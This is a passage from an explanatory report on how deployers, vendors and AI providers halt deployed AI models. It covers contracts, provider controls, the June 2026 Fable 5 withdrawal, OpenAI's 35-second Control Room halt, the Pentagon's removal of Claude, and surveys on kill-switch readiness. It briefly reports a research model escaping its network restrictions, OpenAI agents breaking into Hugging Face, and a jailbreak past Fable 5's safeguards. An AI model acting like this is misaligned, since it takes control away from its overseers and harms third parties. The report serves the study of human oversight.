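A bigger weakness is that stopping the agent through the contract is slow. The payout agent takes 12 actions a minute. If the vendor promises to halt it within an hour of a call and uses the full hour, the agent can take another 720 actions. If nobody answers the call and the halt takes four hours, it can take 2,880. If the insurer's staff block the agent at their own payment system after five minutes, it can take only 60. The contract is therefore most useful before anything goes wrong, when the insurer can use it to make the vendor build a stop control that the insurer's own staff can operate and test.

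A contract also binds only the companies that sign it, which is why Workday could only ask its vendors to cut off Drift. Google Cloud's terms give no benefits to third parties unless the terms state otherwise, so if the records vendor ran its AI on Google's servers, the insurer normally couldn't enforce the vendor's agreement with Google.

The insurer can ask the vendor to take responsibility for the model company's conduct, as Google does for its own subcontractors. But if the vendor bought its model on standard terms, it has no right to make the model company halt, so it may be making a promise it can't keep. The vendor can at least promise to stop its own program from calling the model, which it can do without anyone else's help.

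## How AI companies stop their own models and what happens to their customers

If the medical summaries leave out previous injuries because of a fault in the model, only the company that makes the model can fix it. The company can also take steps that no customer can, such as withdrawing the model from everyone or returning all users to an older version. But it decides when to take them, and its reasons may have nothing to do with the insurer's claims.

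### Five controls in the provider's hands

| Control | Who notices | Example | The insurer's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a model | Every customer | Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 | Stop its own requests |
| Suspend an account | One customer | AWS's right to suspend a customer's access to Bedrock | Delete a key or suspend an employee |
| Restrict a use | Anyone who makes that kind of request | Anthropic's filters for cybersecurity requests | Filter requests at its own gateway |
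| Roll back a version | Everyone on the newest version | The rollback plans that Microsoft asks its developers to write | Pin an older version while the provider offers it |
| Retire a model | Customers still using it on the closing date | OpenAI's retirements, which it announces in advance | Stop using it early |

Withdrawing a model stops the harm everywhere, but it also stops everything useful the model was doing. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began producing racist and antisemitic output, as Perez recounts. That was a fairly easy decision, since hardly anyone can have come to rely on Tay so quickly. A model that thousands of companies use is much harder to withdraw, so the provider will probably try a narrower fix first, which may not work straight away. In 2025 the Grok chatbot began inserting claims about South Africa into answers on unrelated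 subjects, and its operators' first attempts to correct it failed.

Anthropic uses *classifiers* to restrict one kind of use while everything else keeps running. These are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers while the main model works. If a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

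A classifier would be little help with the insurer's summaries. To catch a missing injury, it would have to read the whole medical report and check the summary against it, which is nearly as much work as writing the summary.

A rollback would help the insurer more, but the provider may hesitate because other customers may prefer the new version and the fault might lie in the insurer's own instructions. The insurer has the best chance of persuading the provider if it sends evidence the provider can reproduce. It could run 200 old reports through both versions with the same instructions and count the injuries each one misses. If the old version misses 4 and the new one misses 31 (invented figures), the provider's engineers have a reason to investigate.

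Retirement suits planned changes better than emergencies, because the model keeps running until the retirement date. It can also remove a customer's remedy for a fault. If the insurer has pinned an older version to avoid summaries that leave out injuries, and the provider retires that version, the insurer has to accept the faulty newer version, change supplier or go back to summaries written by people.

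Most of the technology for controlling running models already exists. Ansari used evidence from four vendors to classify twenty such controls, which cover monitoring, verification and enforcement. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider uses the underlying technology commercially. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings and agreed exactly on five. The ratings measure whether the technology is available, not whether it would work well in an emergency.

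Ansari also finds that the controls work reasonably well when the deployer cooperates and the user has limited skill, but that none is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Someone who retrains a model can remove the safeguards built into it, though controls on the provider's platform, such as suspending the account, may still work.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

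Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. A small group of organisations working on cyber defence got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 pm US Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order cited national security but gave no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

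The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it cut off every customer. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

Customers had no useful warning. In much of Europe it was already 11:21 at night when the order arrived. Devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* reports that Simon Willison, a software developer, logged a last successful call to Fable 5 before the API began returning 404 ("not found") errors. Vercel, which runs a gateway to AI models, also suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them it didn't know whether the model would come back.

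| Date in 2026 | What happened | Which customers had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public for Fable 5, selected partners for Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government issues its order | None |
| 26 June | The government approves a partial return of Mythos 5 | A set of US organisations, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls | The same US organisations |
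| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms | The public for Fable 5 |

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds this down to two weeks, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* rounds it up to three. Anthropic gave no date for restoring access to customers who bought the model through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, and promised only to do so as quickly as possible.

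Anthropic's other models kept working, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers can have rebuilt their work around it. The same order against a model in use for a year would have stopped far more work. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but offered no compensation in its statement, and its standard terms exclude liability for the consequences of a suspension.

Whether a customer's software kept working depended partly on failover, the automatic switch to another model. The insurer wants failover when the provider withdraws a working model, but not when the insurer itself switches off a faulty one. PayPal's gateway would not have switched, because it does not retry after a 404 error, so somebody would have had to choose another model by hand on a Friday night. A gateway could handle both cases if it kept a list of approved substitutes and a separate setting for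 models that the customer has stopped.

The government's case for the order is hard to judge because the directive is unpublished and most of the detail comes from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and that blocking models on that basis would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law. When the model returned, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable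 5 and Mythos 5*.

The Fable 5 product that customers got back was slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A deployer that had tested Fable 5 in June would therefore have had to test it again in July before relying on it. On several subscription plans, customers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and needed usage credits after that.

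Anthropic could have suspended any single account, but it could not limit the suspension to foreign nationals because it did not know the nationality of the people using each account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note on the case, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Such checks might let an American insurer keep its access next time, but its employees would have to prove their citizenship before using a chatbot. The checks would not help an insurer in the EU, because almost all its staff would be foreign nationals under the order.

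### Safety frameworks and models already in use

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will deal with dangerous abilities in their models. Perez read the versions current in early October 2026 and found plans for delaying or withholding new models, but very little on halting a model that people are already using.

| Framework | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
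| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Delay development and deployment in two of three scenarios about competitors | No provision for a model already running |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Release only if the remaining risk is acceptable | No provision for stopping a released model |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Withhold release, or halt development at the highest risk level | No provision for stopping a released model |
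| Microsoft, Responsible AI Standard 2 | Describe a plan for rolling back and for turning features off | Overseers must know when and how to interrupt, and discontinuing the system is one option if it proves unfit |

Microsoft's standard dates from 2022 and covers AI systems generally, which may be why it comes closest to what a deployer needs. The other three focus on extreme risks such as cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This promise is voluntary (Fortune, 2026). A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, but top management can reject its recommendations.

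AI companies' safety policies commonly include a promise to halt development and a timetable for testing models, in some cases after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A promise to halt development may not cover models already released, so a company could find a serious problem in one through its own tests and have no published rule about whether to withdraw it.

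There is a reasonable case for concentrating on the period before release, because stopping an unreleased model disrupts no customers and a dangerous ability is easier to contain before millions of people can reach it. A company can also withdraw a released model without having a rule for doing so, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew two models in an evening. But customers can't learn from these frameworks what evidence would lead to a withdrawal, who would decide, or how much notice to expect.

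Perez notes that companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, though each company makes that judgement itself.

The documents are also changing. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to deal with legal requirements, including those of the EU AI Act. Perez's survey doesn't cover it. In August OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

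### OpenAI's 35-second halt

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central control system that "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". The system covers the company's own research jobs, such as training runs, evaluations and data processing, but it does not stop a customer's chatbot or payout agent.

Other AI models monitor the research jobs by reading the working model's reasoning and actions. If one finds a serious problem, it can send the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the servers that run the model find that the job no longer has permission and refuse the request, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers keep a temporary copy of the permissions. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

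The refusal happens at the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into the program (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, 2026). But like any halt at the model, it does not cancel instructions the model has already issued.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request from the frontier research jobs it covers, which engineers call *failing closed*. PayPal's gateway instead keeps applying the last rules that worked. Failing closed is sensible for research, where a false alarm usually causes lost time at worst. If customers' requests were handled the same way, a fault in the safety system could take down every chatbot and claims tool at once.

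An incident in September illustrates how much a fast stop can save. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in its network restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it 3 minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). At the outside, counting from the model's first message:

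halt time = 15 + 3 + 150 = 168 minutes

If the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a 35-second stop, the total would have been under 19 minutes. OpenAI detected the problem quickly, unlike the insurer with its payout agent, so the failed shutdown was the slowest stage.

That quick detection is expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, TechSpot reported in August. If prices followed computing power, an insurer that spends €50,000 a month on a model would pay another €10,000 to have all the model's output monitored as closely.

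OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated. It had already paused some training for two weeks earlier in the summer. OpenAI runs models for customers on a separate, more centralised system. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI says this system already has arrangements for taking models down and handling emergencies, but the report gives no figure for how long it takes to halt a model there.

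### Who is supposed to stop what

OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agentic AI systems divided responsibility for agents among the model's developer, the agent's deployer and the user. It suggested that deployers should make sure users can always shut an agent down. Under that division, the vendor of the payout agent would have to give the insurer a working stop button, while the model company would only have to supply a reliable model.

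By October 2026 OpenAI was proposing that governments regulate AI security. Its cybersecurity paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, asks them to require model developers, companies that host models, deployers and users each "to secure the systems they control". The paper uses "deployer" for an organisation that serves models or AI applications to end users. The insurer would be a deployer when customers use its website chatbot, and a user when its own staff press the drafting button in the records software.

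Dividing responsibility by control is fair in that it doesn't blame anyone for a system they can't control, but it works less well when an agent runs across several companies' systems. The model company can stop the output, the vendor can stop the program and the insurer can block the payments, but none of them has to check that the other two have acted.

The July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is an extreme case of this. OpenAI agents under test got onto the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An insurer with a faulty agent can similarly defend its own payment system, and has no reason to wait for the provider.

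Providers monitor their models after release, but mostly for problems other than errors in a customer's routine work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out how the company handles a model from training to public use. As 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI's AI agents and staff look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or the copying of its models, and for models that misbehave on their own. They can compare evidence from several accounts, which no single customer can do. OpenAI also reserves its strongest tools for cyber defence and the life sciences for users it has vetted. None of this is designed to detect that an insurer's summaries leave out a back injury from 2019, so the insurer has to find and report that fault itself.

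A customer that needs a model stopped may struggle to reach anyone who can act. The main terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft do not require them to stop a model at a customer's request, and none of the four safety frameworks that Perez read provides an emergency line for such requests. Anthropic announced in June that it was setting up a team to monitor its main channels at all hours for reports of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against a power grid, it promises to start countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Security researchers can also submit suspected jailbreaks through a reporting programme.

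A round-the-clock team shows that a provider can staff such a service when it considers the risk serious enough. But that team would not be the right one to handle a claims manager's report of missing injuries. A large customer might negotiate a telephone number and a named engineer, and it should test them on a weekend. Even then, the engineer may be unable to withdraw a model that other customers are satisfied with, so the insurer would still have to stop sending its own requests first.

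## Why organisations keep running AI they could switch off

The insurer can stop sending medical reports to a faulty model within minutes, but somebody then has to read them. Claims handlers who still do this now and then can take over with some overtime. If the insurer has moved most of its handlers to other work, the reports pile up, injured people wait for their money, and a manager may well decide to leave the model on.

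Organisations come to depend on a model in several ways. Programmers write instructions to suit it, and the same instructions may work badly with another model. Staff get out of practice at doing the work themselves, or leave. Security and legal departments approve one supplier, and a replacement has to pass the same checks. The organisation can still switch the model off, but doing so becomes harder, as the Pentagon discovered in 2026 when it was ordered to stop using Claude.

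### "Immediately", within six months

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorised for the US military's classified work, according to Ma (2026) in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and its talks with Anthropic broke down.

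The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the instructions issued on 27 February. President Trump directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but in the same post gave heavy users such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

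The government was calling Anthropic a danger while relying on it for an orderly exit. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during the phase-out, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help. Three days before the order, Hegseth had raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
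|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth order the stop |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer gives its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the orders, but leaves the Pentagon free to change suppliers |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a second designation, made under a different law |
| 27 August | The California court rules the orders and the first designation unlawful |
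| 10 September | A Pentagon official puts the move of classified work at about 90 per cent |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the September ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and keep it out of defence work. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

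No court has questioned the Pentagon's right to stop using Claude in its own work. Even the California court, which found against the government on most points, called it "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The dispute is about the label and about making other organisations stop. The Pentagon had full authority to stop its own use from the first day, but after more than six months it had still not finished doing so.

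### Days for some agencies, months for others

The California court's account shows that civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the order. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week, and the Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks.

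These agencies could probably cut off Claude more easily because many of their staff used it as a separate tool, which an administrator can block without breaking anything else. But a fast cut-off can still disrupt work. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was disabling Claude, and on 2 March told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would have been better to do this before the order. The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

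Contractors also had to find Claude in their own products. Their trade associations told the court of terminated contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray", and said there was no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude's help. The associations were arguing against the order, so they had reason to stress the damage. One supplier to the Food and Drug Administration managed to switch to a competing model.

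The six-month phase-out in effect exempted the organisations that depended most on Claude. A week after the order, Ma reported that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify potential targets. Stopping at once might have harmed operations, and the government evidently considered that worse than six more months with a supplier it had called a risk.

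In April, after the California court had suspended the orders, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had also started to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is particularly good at cybersecurity work. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier.

### How simple is it to swap a model?

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure military networks, called it "simple to swap out the models". This is right in a narrow sense. The surrounding software sends text to a model and gets text back, so an engineer can point it at another model in minutes.

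A replacement model may not do the same job. Palantir's Maven Smart Systems, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, contained prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. One of Reuters' sources expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. A prompt that reliably gets a table of locations from one model may get a paragraph from another, which the next program in the chain can't read.

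Security approvals also slow the switch to a replacement, which must be cleared before it can run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that software changes there can be "excruciating". Installing Microsoft Office takes months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran.

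The people who use the model have to adjust too. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and regular users learn which answers to check twice. Kahn worries that they will keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. At the insurer, a claims handler who knows that the old model mixes up dates may check every date in the new model's summaries but not notice when an injury is missing.

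In March, Pentagon users estimated that replacing Claude across their work could take up to 18 months, mainly because they would have to rebuild integrations, retrain tools and validate systems again, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory set a much shorter deadline, telling its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, ahead of the Pentagon's own deadline, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

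The users' estimate of 18 months now looks too long, at least for classified systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of these systems had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The system that looked hardest to change therefore took well under half the estimated time.

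Michael had led the talks with Anthropic and had every reason to call the move a success. He did not say what the 90 per cent measured, and the users' estimate had also covered software development and internal automation. Moving a system also doesn't prove that people work as well with it afterwards. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. That official mostly blamed the government's own AI platform, which had no API access and no way to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

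On this evidence, the swap took about half a year for an organisation with enormous resources, several willing suppliers and an order from the president. An insurer has fewer systems to move, but also fewer engineers to do the work.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

After the January raid in Venezuela, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the operation. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Michael began to worry about depending on Claude. According to Ma, he imagined the software going down or refusing a request during the next raid, and told Hegseth that the Pentagon had no alternative.

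By March, Michael had set out this worry in an official memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the model might contain hidden biases or *backdoors*, secret ways for its maker to gain access.

Anthropic replied that it could not do this. It supplied the model, but other companies and the Pentagon ran it. A model installed this way doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. It also could not push out an update, because a new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing even the ban on autonomous weapons, which was only a contractual promise. The government offered no contrary evidence, and the California court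 treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a model *before* delivering it, to reflect the company's own moral and political views. The California court found no good reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its product, but the majority in Washington held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such manipulation. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

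The two courts disagreed about how far to trust the supplier, which is a separate question from whether the supplier had an off-switch. A customer that runs a model on its own network doesn't have to fear a sudden withdrawal like that of Fable 5 in June. But it still has to trust whatever the supplier trained into the model, because tests find only the problems that somebody thought to test for. The government conceded that this was no more true of Claude than of any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

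Ordinary refusals are a more likely problem than sabotage. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this, and the court found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. A customer can find such refusals by running its real work through the model before relying on it.

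### When stopping costs more than continuing

Suppose the insurer's tool summarises 1,000 medical reports a day and, after an update, 2 per cent of the summaries leave out an injury. Each omission costs the insurer €600 on average in wrong decisions and corrections. All figures in this example are invented.

continuing = 1,000 × 2% × €600 = €12,000 a day

In the tool's first year, the insurer still has enough people to read every report. Taking them away from other work costs €10 a report:

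stopping, first year = 1,000 × €10 = €10,000 a day

Stopping is cheaper, so the manager switches the tool off. Two years later most of the readers have gone. The remaining staff can read 300 reports a day, and an agency charges €30 for each of the others:

stopping, third year = (300 × €10) + (700 × €30) = €24,000 a day

The fault is as bad as before, but tolerating it now costs half as much as stopping the system. Stopping saves money only when the omission rate is higher than the cost of stopping divided by €600,000, the amount the insurer would lose if every summary were faulty.

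| The insurer's position | Cost of a full stop per day | Stopping pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can read every report | €10,000 | 1.7% omissions |
| Staff can read 300, and an agency reads the rest | €24,000 | 4.0% omissions |
| Staff can read 300, and a tested second model does the rest | €5,800 | 1.0% omissions |

The insurer ended up with more than twice as many missing injuries because it repeatedly saved money on readers. Each saving probably looked sensible at the time, and nobody ever decided to accept the increase.

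The result also depends on whose losses the manager counts. If each omission costs the claimant another €700 in treatment that the insurer wrongly refuses to pay for, the total harm of continuing is 1,000 × 2% × €1,300 = €26,000 a day, and stopping is better even in the third year. An insurer that looks only at its own accounts will leave the tool on for too long. On the first day, nobody knows that the omission rate is 2 per cent. If it could as easily be 6 per cent, a manager should lean towards stopping until somebody has checked a sample.

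A partial stop can be better than either choice. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 reports concern serious injuries and account for 80 per cent of the losses. The remaining staff read those 200, and the tool continues with the others:

partial stop = (200 × €10) + (20% × €12,000) = €4,400 a day

A partial stop is far cheaper than continuing or stopping completely, and it needs no agency. But the insurer must be able to sort the reports by seriousness without the faulty tool and send them to different places. If the programmers did not build that in, they will have to add it during the emergency.

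### Keeping a stop affordable

New bills in the US Congress could force AI companies to shut down their models. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) urges organisations to plan for this. The same preparations help when an organisation itself wants to stop using a model.

Michael's answer was to use several suppliers. He told Vincent that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind its rivals. The Pentagon brought in OpenAI and xAI, and wanted to add Google.

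A second model is useful in an emergency only if the customer has kept it ready. The insurer would need to write separate instructions for it, get it approved separately and regularly compare the two models on real reports. Suppose this work costs €90,000 a year. Suppose also that, during a stop, the second model handles the agency's 700 daily reports for €4 each, including extra checks. It then saves 700 × €26 = €18,200 a day, and pays for itself if the first model is off for at least five days a year. Automatic failover can make the switch faster, but the insurer would still need to test the second model.

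Keeping people on standby is much more expensive. At 20 minutes a report, 700 reports a day need about 33 full-time readers. If each costs €50,000 a year, the insurer would pay €1.65 million a year for people who would have no work on most days. Having them would save €21,000 in agency fees each day the tool was off, so it would have to be off for about 79 days a year to cover their cost.

Maintaining the skill among people who have other jobs is far cheaper. If 33 former readers each spend an hour a week reading three reports by hand, at €30 an hour for 46 weeks, the insurer pays about €46,000 a year. During a stop, they could leave their other work and replace the agency at €10 a report. That would save €14,000 a day, so a stop of a little over three days would cover a year's practice.

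The weekly practice also helps detect faults. If the readers compare their notes with the tool's summaries, they check 99 summaries a week. If 2 per cent of summaries have an omission, the chance that at least one of the 99 does is 1 − 0.98⁹⁹, or about 86 per cent. The insurer would probably learn of the problem within a week, without waiting for a claimant to complain.

An untested plan may depend on things that don't exist. For example, the agency might have promised the same readers to several insurers, which would all call on the same morning if the provider withdrew the model. The insurer can test its plan by switching the tool off for one team on an ordinary working day. If that team handles 100 reports, the rehearsal costs about €1,000. It should include a call to the agency and last until the team has finished its reports, because the first hour will mostly show whether people can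 find the instructions.

The insurer can also learn this from an unplanned outage at the provider, if somebody records how many reports the staff finished, how many had to wait and what mistakes the staff made. A short outage will make the insurer look less dependent than it is, since most reports can wait until the afternoon. If the staff read 300 reports a day and no agency could help, the backlog would grow by 700 a day and reach 4,900 after a week without the model. The insurer would then be under considerable pressure to switch a faulty tool back on.

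## How often AI is stopped and how ready organisations are

An insurer that practised stopping its AI systems would be unusual. In early 2026 ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and privacy, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. Only 12 per cent said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's article on the results. Another 39 per cent did not know whether their organisation had a documented process (ISACA, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026).

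### What the professionals didn't know

ISACA also asked how quickly respondents could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Fifty-six per cent did not know, 32 per cent believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7 per cent thought it would take longer. ISACA's European results were similar. Of 681 people who responded between 6 and 22 February, 59 per cent did not know and 21 per cent said they could do it within half an hour.

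Some of the 59 per cent who did not know how long it would take to stop an AI system may work for organisations that could do it within minutes. At the insurer, for example, a privacy officer may not know how long it takes to revoke the payout agent's login, while an administrator could do it in five minutes. ISACA therefore goes too far in suggesting that, at most European organisations, a faulty system could run unchecked for over half an hour.

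Not knowing how long a halt takes still matters, because halt time includes the time people spend deciding. If the insurer's security staff don't know whether a stop takes five minutes or five hours, they can't tell the claims director what to expect. They may also not know whom to call. When ISACA asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28 per cent of respondents named the board or executives, 18 per cent the head of technology and 13 per cent the head of security, while 20 per cent did not know. The question didn't cover who can order a halt, but an organisation that hasn't settled who is responsible for harm probably hasn't settled that either.

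Of the people who gave a time, 82 per cent (32 ÷ (32 + 7)) expected to finish within an hour. Few of them can have tested this expectation recently if only 12 per cent of organisations test regularly.

The question asked about "an AI system" without distinguishing a model on the organisation's own servers from one that a vendor runs, so the poll can't show whether licensed AI is harder to stop than in-house AI, which is what the insurer would most like to know. The question also didn't define halting. One person who answered "within 60 minutes" may have meant revoking a key, and another emptying a vendor's queue. ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI audit, security and risk, so it benefits if employers conclude that their staff need training.

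### Two alarming figures from vendors

Two software companies have published figures that seem to show that many organisations can't stop their AI at all, but neither company measured whether organisations could. WRITER (2026), which sells a platform for AI agents, gives a figure of 35 per cent. The *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) from Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling sensitive data, gives a figure of 60 per cent.

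| Survey | Figure | What it counts | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, early 2026 | 56% | People who don't know how fast they could halt an AI system | More than 3,400 audit, security and privacy professionals |
| WRITER, December 2025 to January 2026 | 35% | Executives who aren't very confident that they could stop a rogue agent | 1,200 executives |
| Kiteworks, late 2025 | 60% | Organisations with no kill switch in place | 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders |

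WRITER gives three versions of its result. In the press release, 35 per cent of executives "aren't very confident" that they could "pull the plug" on an agent causing financial or reputational damage. A blog post from the same day, WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), says that 35 per cent couldn't do so immediately. The download page for the full report, WRITER's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026), says that 23 per cent can't stop a rogue agent. The two percentages may come from grouping the same answers differently, but the pages don't explain the difference.

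The respondents were also poorly placed to know. According to the download page, they came from six departments, including finance, marketing and human resources, but not IT. A marketing director's doubts are weak evidence about what the IT department can do. Workplace Intelligence, the research firm that ran the survey, also presents it partly as publicity. Its *Case Study* lists more than 100 media features under "business results" and quotes a WRITER executive who praises the firm for "driving lead velocity", meaning a faster supply of potential customers.

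The results table in Kiteworks' report gives 60 per cent as the share of organisations with a kill switch "not in place", but the text repeatedly describes these organisations as unable to terminate a misbehaving agent. An insurer with no product called a kill switch, for example, can still block the agent at its own payment system. Some of the 225 organisations surveyed may also have had no agent to stop, because the survey counted planned agents as well as existing ones.

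The breakdowns rest on very few people. Kiteworks calls government "a generation behind" because 76 per cent of its government respondents lack a kill switch. The government percentages in the report are all consistent with a group of 21 respondents, in which case 76 per cent would be 16 people.

A follow-up survey of 459 people, Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), puts the share without a kill switch at 70 per cent in some places and 79 per cent in others. It defines a kill switch as a formal, documented capability, so an administrator who knows how to cut off an agent but has never written it down doesn't count. Only 64 per cent of the organisations had deployed AI. If all the kill switches belong to those organisations, the share of AI users that have one is:

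using the 70 per cent figure = 30 ÷ 64 = 47 per cent

using the 79 per cent figure = 21 ÷ 64 = 33 per cent

The evidence can't establish Kiteworks' conclusion that the gap has widened since 2025, because it comes from two different samples and includes two answers for the same control. According to both reports, AI analysed the data and helped to write the text, which may explain some of the contradictions.

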